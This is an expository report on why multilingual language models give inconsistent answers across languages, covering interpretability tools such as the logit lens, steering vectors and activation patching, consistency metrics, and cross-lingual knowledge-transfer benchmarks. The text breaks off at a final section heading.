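# Why shared internal representations fail to produce consistent answers across languages

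## How a multilingual model answers a question, and how consistency is measured

A multilingual language model is a program that produces text in many languages from a single set of learned numbers, its weights. Such a model may answer the same question differently in two languages. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not those answers are correct. When consistency is low, the facts a user receives can depend on the language they use. On moral questions, low consistency also raises doubt about whether the model's answers reflect any single judgment.

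*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and trained mostly on English, responded to a Chinese prompt meaning "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". Partway through the computation, the model's leading candidate was the correct answer in English, "Ottawa", but it answered with the Chinese word for "Toronto".

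### From prompt to reply

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of the English model GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and that of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, has more than 250,000. A name often takes several tokens, and this has caused problems in grading. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" can both begin with the token "Ant", so a researcher who checks only the first token cannot tell which city the model was about to name. Wang and colleagues found that BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, in South America. The names of the two continents start with the same token in Chinese, so first-token grading would have marked the answer correct. Both teams therefore grade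 the whole reply.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers (Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42). The list that the model holds for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation, which also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens. By the last layers, the hidden state of the prompt's final token (the colon in the Canada question) must contain what the model needs to choose the next token. Many measurements in this field use the hidden state at that position.

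After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different replies. The spread of these replies is the response variance. A difference between one sampled English reply and one sampled Hindi reply may therefore come from the random draw rather than the language.

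Hidden states for the same question in different languages tend to be most alike in the middle layers and to separate again in the late layers. Researchers use the term "shared space" for the region where the same content in different languages lies close together. In this report, recall means retrieving an answer's content from the weights, and conversion is the late-layer step that turns this content into words of the answer language. Wang and colleagues interpret LLaMA2 as having recalled Canada's capital but failed to convert it.

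### The logit lens

That reading depends on being able to find "Ottawa" in the middle of the stack. The tool for this is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. All hidden states in a model have the same length, so the output step, although built for the last layer, can run on any earlier one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the formula for the model's real output adds the updates from all the remaining layers to $h_\ell$ inside the brackets. The lens sets those updates to zero, which gives the ranking of the vocabulary the model would produce if it stopped at layer $\ell$. For answers longer than one token, researchers can feed in the answer token by token and combine the probabilities.

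The lens has weaknesses as evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that a word ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The model also wasn't trained to make its intermediate states readable this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore analyzes only the last ten layers and treats the result as an indication of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

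The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues compared its average word probabilities with those of the final layer in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and at most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top word was often the input token. These problems arise partly because the same feature can take a different form at different layers. To address this, Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, and applies it before the output step so that the readout matches the final output as closely as possible.

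The tuned lens's correction may introduce its own distortion. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states to identify the language a model was "working in": the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric probe that determines which language's cluster of states each state resembles. The methods disagreed. On open-ended prompts, the logit lens leaned towards English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, perhaps because its training pulls intermediate readings towards the final answer.

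For the Canada question, a bias towards English could explain why the middle-layer word appeared in English, but it gives no obvious reason for Ottawa to rank above Toronto. The reading is therefore fair evidence that the right city was decodable in the middle layers, and much weaker evidence that LLaMA2 "thinks in English". The lens cannot show whether the late layers used "Ottawa".

### Steering vectors

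To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the answer changes. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction that pushes the processing one way. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, built theirs from questions that exist both in English and in another language $m$:

$$v^\ell_{m\to en} = \text{mean over question pairs of } \big[h_\ell(q_{en}) - h_\ell(q_m)\big]$$

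They then added $\gamma \cdot v^\ell_{m\to en}$ to the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A positive $\gamma$ makes the state more like the one an English prompt would have produced, and a negative $\gamma$ makes it less like it. They computed the vectors from 50 questions per dataset and tested on other questions. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, positive values raised accuracy in the other languages, with a peak at a $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, and made the answers agree more with the English ones. Negative values lowered both accuracy and agreement.

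Larger models gained less. On two of the three datasets, the answers from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 seemed to agree more with its English answers but become less accurate.

This is stronger evidence than a lens reading because the intervention changes the model's behavior. However, the vector averages all the differences between English and, say, Hindi prompts, so a successful intervention does not show which difference caused the change. Both techniques also require access to a model's internals, which is why much of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from small open models, most of them now several generations old.

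### Ten facts in two languages

Consistency can be measured from a model's answers alone, but papers use the word for several different quantities. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the same ten facts in English and in Hindi. The model gets eight right in English and five in Hindi, including four that it gets right in both. Let $F_{en}$ and $F_{hi}$ be the sets of facts the model gets right in English and in Hindi.

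Positive transfer from English to Hindi is the share of the English successes that are also Hindi successes:

$$\text{tr}^+(en, hi) = \frac{|F_{en} \cap F_{hi}|}{|F_{en}|} = \frac{4}{8}$$

The Hindi-to-English score divides the same four facts by five, which gives 4/5. The overlap of correct answers does not depend on direction. It divides the number of facts right in both languages by the number right in at least one, which is 4/9 here. The same set of answers therefore scores 50%, 80% or 44%, depending on the measure and its direction.

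Jiang and colleagues introduced the overlap ratio in *X-FACTR* (2020). In M-BERT, an early multilingual model, even English and Dutch had only 34% of their correct predictions in common. Wang and colleagues use the same ratio. Liu and colleagues, who always pair English with another language, define it as the number of questions answered correctly in both languages divided by the number answered correctly in at least one. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, defines its consistency score the same way. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the directed share and calls that consistency. Lim and colleagues adapt the directed share under the name of positive transfer. Scores based on the overlap ratio can't be compared with scores based on the directed share without checking the denominators.

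The transfer ratio also does not show whether knowledge moved between languages. In the example, if success in Hindi were unrelated to success in English, one would expect the model to answer 80% of its five Hindi successes correctly in English too, because 80% is its overall accuracy in English. That is four facts, the number observed. Even a ratio above that level is weak evidence by itself, because some questions are easy in every language. Ifergan and colleagues add that a model could store a separate copy of a fact for each language and still answer consistently.

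### Measures that rank the answers

Overlap and positive transfer leave out wrong answers. Yet a model that names the same wrong city in English and in Spanish is consistent in the ordinary sense. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed RankC to count such cases. Every question comes with a fixed list of $N$ candidate answers, translated into all the languages, and the model ranks them by probability. For a question $q$ and its translation $q'$ the score is

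$$\text{consist}(q,q') = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

where $P@j$ is the proportion of the top $j$ candidates that the two rankings share. The weights shrink fast, so the top of the list counts most. RankC is the average over all questions.

The paper's worked example is a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. The English ranking is Italian, English, Russian, and the Spanish ranking is Italian, Russian, English. The first candidates match, so $P@1$ is 1. The top two share one language, so $P@2$ is 1/2, and $P@3$ is 1 because both lists contain the same three languages. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88. The score is high even though both lists rank Italian first and the film's original language is English.

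Questions in BMLAMA, the dataset from Qi and colleagues, have about ten candidates. If two languages share the top candidate on every question, RankC is at least 63%, which the team uses as its threshold for high consistency. The formula implies that two unrelated rankings score about 16% on average with ten candidates and about 38% with four. The 25% average that the team found for BLOOM-3b is therefore not far above the chance level for ten candidates.

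The number of candidate answers also complicates comparisons between datasets. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a RankC for Qwen2.5-7B of 39% on BMLAMA and 66% on MMMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question. Some of that gap arises because rankings of fewer options overlap more by chance.

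Wang and colleagues reject RankC because it relies on next-token prediction, which they consider unreliable across languages. If they mean grading by the first token, the objection seems too strong, since the scoring rule Qi and colleagues give for models of this type averages over all the tokens of the completed sentence. A more basic limit is that RankC needs a list of candidate answers. For open-ended answers, Qi, Wang and colleagues had to measure how similar the replies were in meaning instead.

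Lim and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, a more familiar statistic. They rank the options of every multiple-choice question in each language, join the ranks into one list per language, and compute the correlation between the lists. A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no relation. Unlike RankC, this measure gives no extra weight to the top answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B on a multilingual exam test, the average correlation between languages was 0.42, with 48% accuracy and 66% positive transfer.

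### Why accuracy and consistency come apart

If every question has one right answer, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. But a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, because it can be "consistently wrong", as *MultiLoKo* puts it. For models that aren't perfectly accurate, accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. Qi and colleagues found that a fivefold increase in the size of BLOOM models raised accuracy from 21% to 26%, but RankC only from 23% to 25%. Among newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B have almost the same RankC on MMMLU, about 66% and 67%, although Qwen2.5 answers 56% of the questions correctly and Aya 49%.

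The overlap ratio does not separate consistency from accuracy well. If a model answers eight questions correctly in English and five in Hindi, the ratio cannot exceed 5/8, however well the model shares knowledge between the languages. Liu and colleagues found that in OLMo-7B, an English-centred open model, each language's overlap with English closely followed the model's accuracy in that language. Facts the model got right in the other language were almost always right in English too, so the ratio came close to the accuracy in that language divided by the accuracy in English. A rise in overlap therefore mostly reflected a rise in accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes sorting answer pairs by whether both, one or neither of the answers is right, then testing whether a method increases agreement after accounting for these categories.

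Some questions have no single correct answer. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. A model that gave the same answer in both languages would be more consistent but less useful. Moral questions often lack agreed correct answers too, and without them, accuracy, overlap and positive transfer are undefined.

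The remaining option is to measure plain agreement, ideally corrected for chance. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) uses Fleiss's kappa, $\kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between languages and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each answer occurs overall. The correction can be large. For example, if a model answers "permissible" to 90% of moral questions in each of two languages, and its answers in one language are statistically independent of its answers in the other, they will agree about 82% of the time but kappa will be about zero.

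## What similar middle layers show and what they leave out

Consistency scores compare a model's answers. The evidence for a shared space comes instead from the hidden states that precede those answers.

### English words in the middle layers

The best-known early evidence came from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether LLaMA2 uses English as an internal pivot when it works in other languages. The model's training text was 89.7% English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. The team chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could use the logit lens to measure the probability of the Chinese answer, and of its English counterpart "flower", at every layer.

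In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The English word rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71 onwards. The two smaller versions behaved the same way.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that LLaMA2 works with concepts rather than English words, but that its concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because it was trained heavily on English. Another measurement had made them cautious about concluding that the model translates into English, works out the answer there and translates it back. Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector in the output matrix $W_U$, and a word scores highly when the hidden state points towards its vector. The team measured how close the hidden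 states came to the word vectors overall, on a scale where a typical word vector is at 100%. The hidden states were at only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore does not directly affect which word the lens displays.

Models with a more even training mix show less of this pattern. Wang and colleagues identified the language of the ten top-ranked words at each layer. English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2-7B, while BLOOM-560M, whose training data was 31% English, had a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. Bayazit and colleagues ran a similar translation test on LLaMA2-7B, Aya 23 8B and Apertus 8B, in increasing order of multilingual ability. English competed less strongly with the target language in Aya than in LLaMA2, and less still in Apertus. The detour through English therefore looks more like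 a product of English-heavy training than a general feature of multilingual models. Its apparent size also depends on the probe, since the lenses disagreed.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. They gave LLaMA2-7B two prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They then copied the last token's hidden state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

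When they did this at any layer up to 11, the model still output "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it output "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and for a few layers the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

This result does not prove that the concept is independent of language. The model might hold a specifically German version of "book" and translate it with machinery for that language pair. To test this, the team averaged the hidden states for the same concept over several input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ languages is

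$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part of the representation survives averaging across languages. The team averaged states from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt, which raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should not have been able to use the average. Averaging over different prompts with a single language pair did not produce this gain. The improvement also appeared in other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

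This is stronger evidence for a shared space than any similarity score, because the models could use the averaged state to produce the right word. But it covers only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), and they leave open whether language and concept mix in subtler ways. The pattern of language being determined before concept may also be specific to translation, since they note that parallel work on factual questions found the opposite order.

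### From single words to facts

Knowing what a lemon is differs from knowing that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Wang and colleagues therefore compared hidden states for whole questions, using a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in 7. Their measure was cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two hidden states and ignores their lengths:

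$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In both models, the average similarity between English and the other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell in the last layers. Even distant pairs such as English and Arabic showed the same pattern.

The team measured similarity using the state of the last token, and every prompt ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:". In LLaMA2, the last token was usually the same colon across languages, which made the states similar in the early layers before the model had processed much of the question. Chinese and Japanese, which have their own colons, did not show this early similarity. BLOOM often merges the colon with the word before it, so its early similarity was lower. The early part of the curve therefore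 reflects punctuation more than meaning.

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of question pairs to find out what kind of content produced the similarity in the middle layers. The two questions in each pair were in different languages.

| Pair of questions | Example | Where similarity drops in LLaMA2-7B | Where it drops in BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different relation, different answer | Capital of Canada and official language of Spain | About layer 9 | About layer 9 |
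| Same relation, different answer | Capital of Canada and capital of Spain | From layer 12 | From layer 15 |
| Same fact | Capital of Canada in both languages | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

At around layer 9, the states for a question about a capital began to differ from those for a question about an official language. A few layers later, the states for Canada's capital also began to differ from those for Spain's. States for the same fact stayed close until the model started to convert the answer into the output language. All three kinds of pair share the same prompt ending, so the final colon cannot explain the gaps between them.

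The higher similarity between two questions about the same fact could come from their shared subject, Canada, alone, without the model having retrieved their shared answer, Ottawa. Wang and colleagues also found, using the logit lens, that the correct answer began to climb the rankings at about the same layers, 12 in LLaMA2 and 15 in BLOOM. Together, the two results make it plausible that the states share the answer, at least on average.

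### A baseline for 0.8

Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the text, a property called anisotropy, so a cosine of 0.8 is not necessarily high. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured anisotropy in 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where languages overlapped most, random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99.

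The lowest of these baselines, 0.86, is for BLOOM-560M, one of the two models in which Wang and colleagues found a peak of about 0.8. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one study used ordinary sentences and the other used the last token of factual prompts. But a peak of 0.8 alone isn't evidence of shared meaning. The gaps between the three kinds of question pair are better evidence, because unrelated questions give a baseline within the same experiment.

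Another remedy is to correct the score. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the average cosine similarity $\mu$ between unrelated questions as the zero point, so a raw similarity $s$ becomes $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$. In several Qwen models, $\mu$ was above 0.90. If $\mu$ is 0.90, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5.

Different measures of sharing can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Holmström and colleagues compared four such measures with how well skills carried over between languages. They trained each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension, and tested it in other languages. CKA, a widely used measure that compares the overall pattern of distances between sentences in two languages, had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with success in the other languages. Interlingual local overlap (ILO), which records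 how often the five nearest neighbours of each hidden state come from other languages, reached 0.90.

BLOOM-560M scored 0.25 on ILO, not far above the 0.15 of OPT-6.7B, a model trained mostly on English. BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.40 and Qwen3-8B 0.63. Holmström and colleagues found no clear multilingual sharing in BLOOM-560M, which weakens the case for using it as an example of a shared space. The ILO results cover 21 models from only five families. The test also measured task skills rather than agreement on facts, so a high ILO score does not predict that a model will name the same capital in every language.

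### The language remains readable

The middle layers are not fully independent of language, because it is easy to tell from a hidden state which language the prompt was in. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes on six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained the probes to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese from the hidden state of its final token alone.

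Before the first layer, the probes averaged about 20% accuracy, which is chance for five languages. After the first layer, accuracy was 76 points higher on average, so the models had already passed information about the language from the rest of the sentence to the final token. Averaged over layers, accuracy was between 93% and 96% for five of the models. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 85.5%, mainly because the probes identified Chinese only 72% of the time.

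*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a study of how to control a model's output language, places language information in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes identified the language, out of 32, with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The average states of different languages differed most in direction between layers 22 and 32, and neurons that respond to particular languages clustered in layers 24 to 28. *CLaS-Bench* takes this as a sign that the early layers are independent of language. Kim and Lee's results count against that interpretation, because their probes reached 99.8% accuracy after a single layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets of results are compatible if language information is small but detectable from the start and becomes a large part of the state only near the output.

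Holmström and colleagues found that this trace can lie outside the directions along which hidden states vary most. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where languages overlapped most, just two directions accounted for 98% of the variation between hidden states. A probe identified the language no better than chance from the main directions, but 96% to 99% of the time from the remaining ones. BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B showed the same split. A similarity score that mainly reflects the largest directions can therefore miss information that a probe recovers almost perfectly.

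As with the logit lens, a probe may read information that the model does not use. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested this with steering vectors along the direction that best separated two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push towards Chinese at layer 18 of 24 raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts to 99%, while random pushes of the same size reached only 3%. But when Srivastav removed the language direction from early or middle layers during Chinese prompts, the replies stayed about 89% Chinese. They fell to 18% only when he removed it at the final layer. The middle-layer direction can change the output language, but the model does not depend on it alone.

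Srivastav describes the changes as preserving meaning, but one of the published examples doesn't fit that description. In its normal Chinese reply, Qwen confirmed that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. When a push at layer 20 switched the reply to English, the model denied that the committee had announced his win. A single reply from a two-billion-parameter model proves little, but it suggests that changing the language part of a state can also change the facts in the answer.

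### How a second language moves English concepts

The content part of a hidden state may not be neutral either. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning another language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

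Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so the team first rotated one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 different English concepts on 50 contrasts. For the contrast between white and red, for example, they drew a line from one word to the other and measured where "wedding dress" fell along it. For each contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is the average difference in position over the set of concepts $C$:

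$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\langle x_w^a, \hat u_i^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, \hat u_i^b\rangle\right|$$

Here $x_w$ is the state for concept $w$, and $\hat u_i$ is the direction of the contrast. The team then subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. A result of zero therefore means that the disagreement is no more than ordinary variation between training runs would produce.

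The excess was above zero in all 32 comparisons, which covered eight languages and four ways of matching the training, although the uncertainty was large for some languages. When the bilingual and English-only models were trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with the same documents and 0.18 with different ones. When total training was matched instead, so that the bilingual models were trained on half as much English, the median was 0.53 with the same documents and 0.32 with different ones. The same concept could also move in opposite directions depending on which language was added.

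On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers. In the comparisons with shared documents, the mean excess was 0.386 for the models' hidden states and 0.014 for their input word vectors. Longer vectors inside the models could account for part of that gap, but the peak in the middle layers remained after the team scaled all vectors to the same length.

The effect was much smaller when Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours. The excess inside the models was only 0.015, less than the 0.029 for the input vectors. Concepts shifted along the chosen contrasts but mostly kept their neighbours. The models were also very small, each bilingual condition had only one training run, and the team wrote the contrasts by hand. They did not test whether the shifts changed any output, or compare an English question with a Chinese one inside the same model. The experiment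 does show that the languages in the training data can shape the content of a shared space, even for concepts expressed in English.

### Nearly parallel states with opposite answers

A small example shows how two states can be very similar and still lead to different answers. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first codes the topic of the question, Canada's capital. The second decides the answer: the model says "Ottawa" if it is positive and "Toronto" if it is negative. The English question produces the state $(10, 1)$ and the Hindi question $(10, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is

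$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The model answers "Ottawa" in English, where its state is $(10, 1)$, and "Toronto" in Hindi, where its state is $(10, -1)$. Nearly all of the similarity between the states comes from the first number, which has no influence on the answer. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of $-1$. Less similar states can also give the same answer. A state of $(2, 4)$ has a cosine of only 0.53 with the English state, yet it also gives "Ottawa".

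Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for such differences. If two states have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance between them is still 63% of that length. The example proves only that this kind of disagreement is possible.

A cosine similarity well above a suitable baseline is evidence that a model represents the content of two questions in a similar way. It doesn't show that the model uses the same stored fact to answer both, because separate copies of the fact could also produce similar states, and a model can align words across languages without sharing the facts about them. A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee the same answer; Wang and colleagues trace many wrong answers to the conversion into the output language.

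These similarity measurements come from single words, ordinary sentences and factual questions, so even the claim that models represent moral questions similarly across languages is an extrapolation. Versions of a dilemma in two languages share the same people, actions and consequences, which could make their hidden states very similar. But the verdict might depend on a much smaller part of the state, so it could still differ between languages.

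## Facts learned in one language and missing in another

Even when a question produces similar hidden states in two languages, a model often fails to retrieve the same fact in both. It may answer correctly in the source language, where it mainly learned the fact, but fail in a target language. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) called this failure the crosslingual knowledge barrier in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*.

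Poor translation alone does not explain the barrier. GPT-4 scored 88.7 on a standard quality measure when translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, close to Google Translate's 89.0. But a translation prompt contains the text to translate, while a factual question requires the model to find the answer in its weights.

### Why translated tests are not enough

Comparing a model's scores on translated questions does not reliably show whether it shares facts across languages. A model that answers correctly in English and French may have a separate copy of the fact for each language. A lower score in French is also ambiguous, because the fact may have been rare in the French training text. Researchers can seldom check this, since most developers do not publish their training data.

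Several benchmarks show large differences between languages but do not settle this question. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tests national facts in seven languages. It divides the number of entities a model covers in all seven by the number it covers in at least one. Most open models score low, often near 5%. However, this measure is strict. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly in each language, independently of the others, would score only about 21%. *MultiLoKo* uses a less strict measure, the overlap of correct answers between two languages, and even the best models it tests score below 50%.

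*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) tests models on facts about countries in 13 languages. It compares a model's error rate in the language associated with a country to its error rate in other languages. Its Knowledge Transferability Score depends only on the difference between the two rates. A model with an error rate of 20 in both cases gets a perfect score of 1, while a model with rates of 20 and 2 scores lower. Equal error rates do not show that the model gets the same facts right in both cases, let alone that it learned them only once.

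### Mixed-language questions

Chua and colleagues tried to make models connect languages by mixing several in one question. They used MMLU, an exam-style test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. In the "mixup" version, they translated the question and each option into languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Even a model that had studied the subject separately in all five languages would have to connect the languages to find the right option.

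All 15 models did worse on this version than on the English one. GPT-4 fell from 81.82% to 68.61%, and Llama 3 8B from 60.54% to 48.62%.

Part of the drop has little to do with knowledge, because the models tended to avoid an option that was not in English, whether it was right or wrong. When the team translated only the correct option and left everything else in English, accuracy was lower than in any other version. When they translated only one wrong option, accuracy rose above the all-English score.

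Exam questions rarely switch between five languages, so the mixed format may also cause errors on facts the model has learned. When Chua and colleagues put five worked examples in the same format before each question, GPT-4's score rose to 77.71%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to its English score without examples. Five examples can't have supplied the missing facts in 57 subjects, so much of the original drop probably came from the format.

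Llama 3 8B gained less. Mixed-language examples raised its mixed-language score to 51.65%, but English examples raised its English score to 65.00%, so the gap between the two scores did not shrink. The results are consistent with a knowledge barrier in both models but do not measure its size.

In a second, more controlled set of tests, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned several models only on English Wikipedia articles related to Harry Potter, then quizzed them in five languages. The models did best in English both before and after fine-tuning. But their earlier training data probably already included text about Harry Potter in several languages.

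The other test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. No model could have been trained on these facts before, and again the models answered best in English. The grading may have exaggerated the difference, because the team scored every reply by how many words it shared with the English answer, so a correct reply in French would have scored poorly. The team chose this method because the models, after fine-tuning in English, tended to reply in English even to French questions.

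### Facts from a single edition of Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) collects real facts that models probably encountered in only one language. For example, German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, but the other 11 editions in the study do not. A model that can name Meister when asked in Hindi has probably used something it learned in German.

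The team sampled 100 articles from each of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, using the July 2023 versions. Each article had at least 100 views that year and no equivalent in the other 11 editions. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context where a translation would need it. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify the Israeli version. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

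ECLeKTic has two scores. The transfer score is the directed share described earlier: of the questions a model answers correctly in the source language, the share it also answers correctly in the target language. The overall score is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly in both languages, so it equals source-language accuracy multiplied by the transfer score.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score shows that it knew about 64% of the facts in their source languages. GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67.0%. OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, had an overall score of 1.6% and a transfer score of 17.2%. Among seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, while the overall score kept rising, mostly because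 larger models knew more facts in the source language.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer scores on ECLeKTic varied greatly between pairs of languages, from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian, although only 16 of the questions are German. Transfer was generally better between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but also uses the Latin alphabet, and transfer between Indonesian and those languages was about as good as transfer among them.

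To find out why transfer fails, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly informative hints:

| Information in the prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62.3% |
| General hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| Name of the source language | 70.0% |
| Title of the source article | 75.8% |
| Text from the source article | 96.0% |

The last row shows that the model could understand the translated questions and answer them from a foreign text. Naming the source language raised the score by almost eight points, even though the name does not reveal the answer. At least some of the missing facts were therefore in the model's weights, but the model did not recall them when given the question alone. The article title is weaker evidence, because a title can contain part of the answer.

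The design assumes that each model's training data included the fact repeatedly in the source language and rarely or never in the others. A missing Wikipedia article doesn't guarantee that the fact was rare in a language, because newspapers or fan sites may cover the subject, and someone may have translated the article since 2023. Some questions also contain clues to the answer. For example, a model can work out which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in from the fact that Bremerhaven is a German city, even if its training data never mentioned the radio station. Both problems would make transfer look better than it is.

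*LiveCLKTBench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses recent, dated facts and checks them against what each model already knows, to reduce the risk that the model has seen them before. Transfer across its five languages depended on how closely related the languages were, and transfer from one language to another often differed from transfer in the reverse direction.

### ECLeKTic scores in 2026

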